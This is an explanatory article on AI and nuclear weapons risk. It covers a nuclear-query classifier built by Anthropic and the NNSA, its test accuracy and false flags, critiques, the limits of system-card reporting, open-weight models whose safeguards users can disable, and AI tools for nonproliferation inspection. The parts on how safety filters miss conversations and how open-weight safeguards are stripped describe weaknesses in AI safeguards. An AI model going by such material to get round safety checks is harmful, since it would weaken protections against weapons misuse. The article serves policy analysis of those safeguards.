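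The NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, so neither could share its most useful data. Instead, they tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts, and the NNSA checked that the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

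These percentages imply that roughly three-quarters of the test prompts were worrying. Such conversations are rare in real use, which makes false alarms a much bigger problem, as it does for missile warning systems. If ten conversations in a million were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, it would catch nine or ten of the dangerous ones but also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. A test with a few hundred prompts, most of them worrying, could easily miss an error rate that low.

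The classifier did produce false flags once Anthropic began running it on a share of Claude's real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second program, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This was a better test than the invented prompts because nobody had designed it around the classifier. However, Anthropic does not say how many dangerous conversations the classifier missed, and may be unable to find out.

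Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, has a background in nuclear safety. According to the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, she considers Anthropic's promise both a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, its classifier has nothing to protect.

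Khlaaf is right that the test results do not show that Claude was dangerous to begin with, because they measure only how well the classifier recognises a subject. But a model can be useful without knowing any secrets if it can find, combine and explain public information, which is what the experts in Vienna expected AI to do. The results of the NNSA's year of testing might settle how much this matters, but the agency has not published them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the filter blocks a serious danger or a very small one.

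### What the labs publish about nuclear risk

Leading AI companies publish a report, often called a system card, with each major model. Many of these reports have a section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the published work has concentrated on biology. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 focused the threat scenarios in that section on biological weapons. OpenAI, however, examined nuclear risks from an earlier model, o1. It recruited nine radiological and nuclear specialists, many with government or industry experience, to question a version that had not yet been trained to refuse dangerous requests.

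More recent findings are stronger, but they also concern other weapons. Anthropic treats several of its models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, as able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons to people with basic technical training. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's conclusions, recommends that the company develop new tests and work with independent assessors. Anthropic's conclusion does not apply to nuclear weapons, which need material that is far harder to get, but it also does not show that the nuclear risk is low.

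Nuclear risk is harder to assess partly because of secrecy. To judge whether its model is dangerous, a company needs realistic information about threats and weaknesses, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that governments and nuclear operators keep much of this secret. Under American law, a company whose tests produced sensitive weapons information might also find, like Phillips, that it could not legally distribute the results. Companies can more easily be open about hacking because researchers can build a practice network that contains no state secrets. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, compares several models on named hacking tests.

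Testing whether AI models could help someone acquire nuclear weapons draws on classified information, so governments have to do much of it themselves or supply people with security clearances. As a result, the public has less information about this risk than about other AI risks. A short nuclear section in a system card may mean that testers found little, or that they could not publish what they found.

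### Models that anyone can download

A classifier protects only the service it runs on. Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run a private copy and change it. The developer cannot see what users ask that copy or withdraw the model if it later discovers a danger. Case Lackner and Kara warn that a malicious user can easily disable the safeguards in such models. They add that some developers may leave safeguards out through haste, ignorance or malice.

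Anthropic planned to share its method through the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could build similar filters. This would help with services that companies run themselves, but someone seeking dangerous help can choose whichever capable model has the weakest protection.

Developers could instead remove sensitive material from the training data, so that every copy of the model has the same protection. The Frontier Model Forum calls this approach promising but says its effectiveness is still an open question. Deciding what to remove is also difficult, because much of the relevant physics and engineering has ordinary uses. Allison and Herzog suggest extending export controls to open-weight models that users could adapt for weapons work. These controls could slow the release of future models but would not affect copies that people already have.

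Since filters cannot cover every model, Case Lackner and Kara expect the people who protect nuclear sites to bear most of the burden. They advise operators and regulators to reconsider how much information they publish, because AI can combine documents that once seemed harmless on their own. But people who live near a nuclear plant have good reasons to want to know how safe it is, and the industry's openness has helped them find out.

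### AI on the inspectors' side

Inspectors and intelligence agencies can use the same technology. Allison and Herzog describe four areas in which it is already in use or under development:

| Area | What AI does | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images | Sorts large numbers of pictures and looks for changes or unusual heat | Governments deliberately disguise sites |
| Trade | Looks for suspicious patterns in shipping, customs and financial records | Depends on countries sharing their data |
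| Nuclear tests | Helps to tell explosions from earthquakes | Very small explosions are hard to identify |
| IAEA inspections | Reviews camera footage and flags anything unusual | Works only where inspectors have access |

AI may help trade monitoring the most, because software with access to every country's records of refused sales could quickly find patterns that no single exporter would notice. However, AI does not remove the commercial and intelligence concerns that often make governments reluctant to share these records.

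There is little public evidence of how well these tools perform. Montgomery reports that pilot studies have had mixed results. In some, researchers trained software to find signs of nuclear proliferation in news articles, and it missed known risks. Tests that combined heat-sensing satellites with AI showed early promise, according to Allison and Herzog, but software still has difficulty finding hidden sites on its own. Neither article gives error rates as specific as those for the Claude classifier, and software has improved greatly since the trials Montgomery cites.

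The best-known successes in finding missile sites still relied a lot on people. Independent analysts using commercial satellite images have found North Korean missile launch sites and new Chinese missile fields in the Gobi desert. AI can direct such analysts to the images most worth examining. But only a handful of secret enrichment plants are known, so AI has few examples to learn from, and a government that studies how analysts found the last plant can build the next one differently.

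AI also cannot replace inspectors' access to nuclear sites. A program can review a month of camera footage from an enrichment plant overnight, but only if the cameras are still in place. Image analysis cannot establish how much enriched uranium Iran has now.

Approval can take years, even for good tools. The IAEA has to show that a method is reliable before it bases a finding on it, and member states worry about their sovereignty and commercial secrets. Inspectors also need to explain their conclusions to governments that will dispute them, which is difficult if they cannot see how the software reached its results. Companies selling AI to the public face few of these delays. This difference is the most convincing part of Allison and Herzog's contrast between smooth and stepwise growth.

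To shorten the wait, they propose a joint effort by governments, inspection bodies and technology companies to develop new sensors and AI tools and deploy them quickly. NPT members have shown limited interest in such work. At a preparatory meeting in 2025, they again sidelined the use of new technology for detection and verification, according to the European Leadership Network's *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore*.

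Herzog has since proposed a smaller project, listed in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New Tools & Emerging Technologies*. In a six-month pilot, the United States and China would test whether AI can better protect civilian nuclear material and facilities from theft, sabotage and terrorism. The pilot would avoid the weapons programmes that each country most wants to hide. If the two governments published the results, the pilot could also provide some of the missing evidence about how well these tools work.
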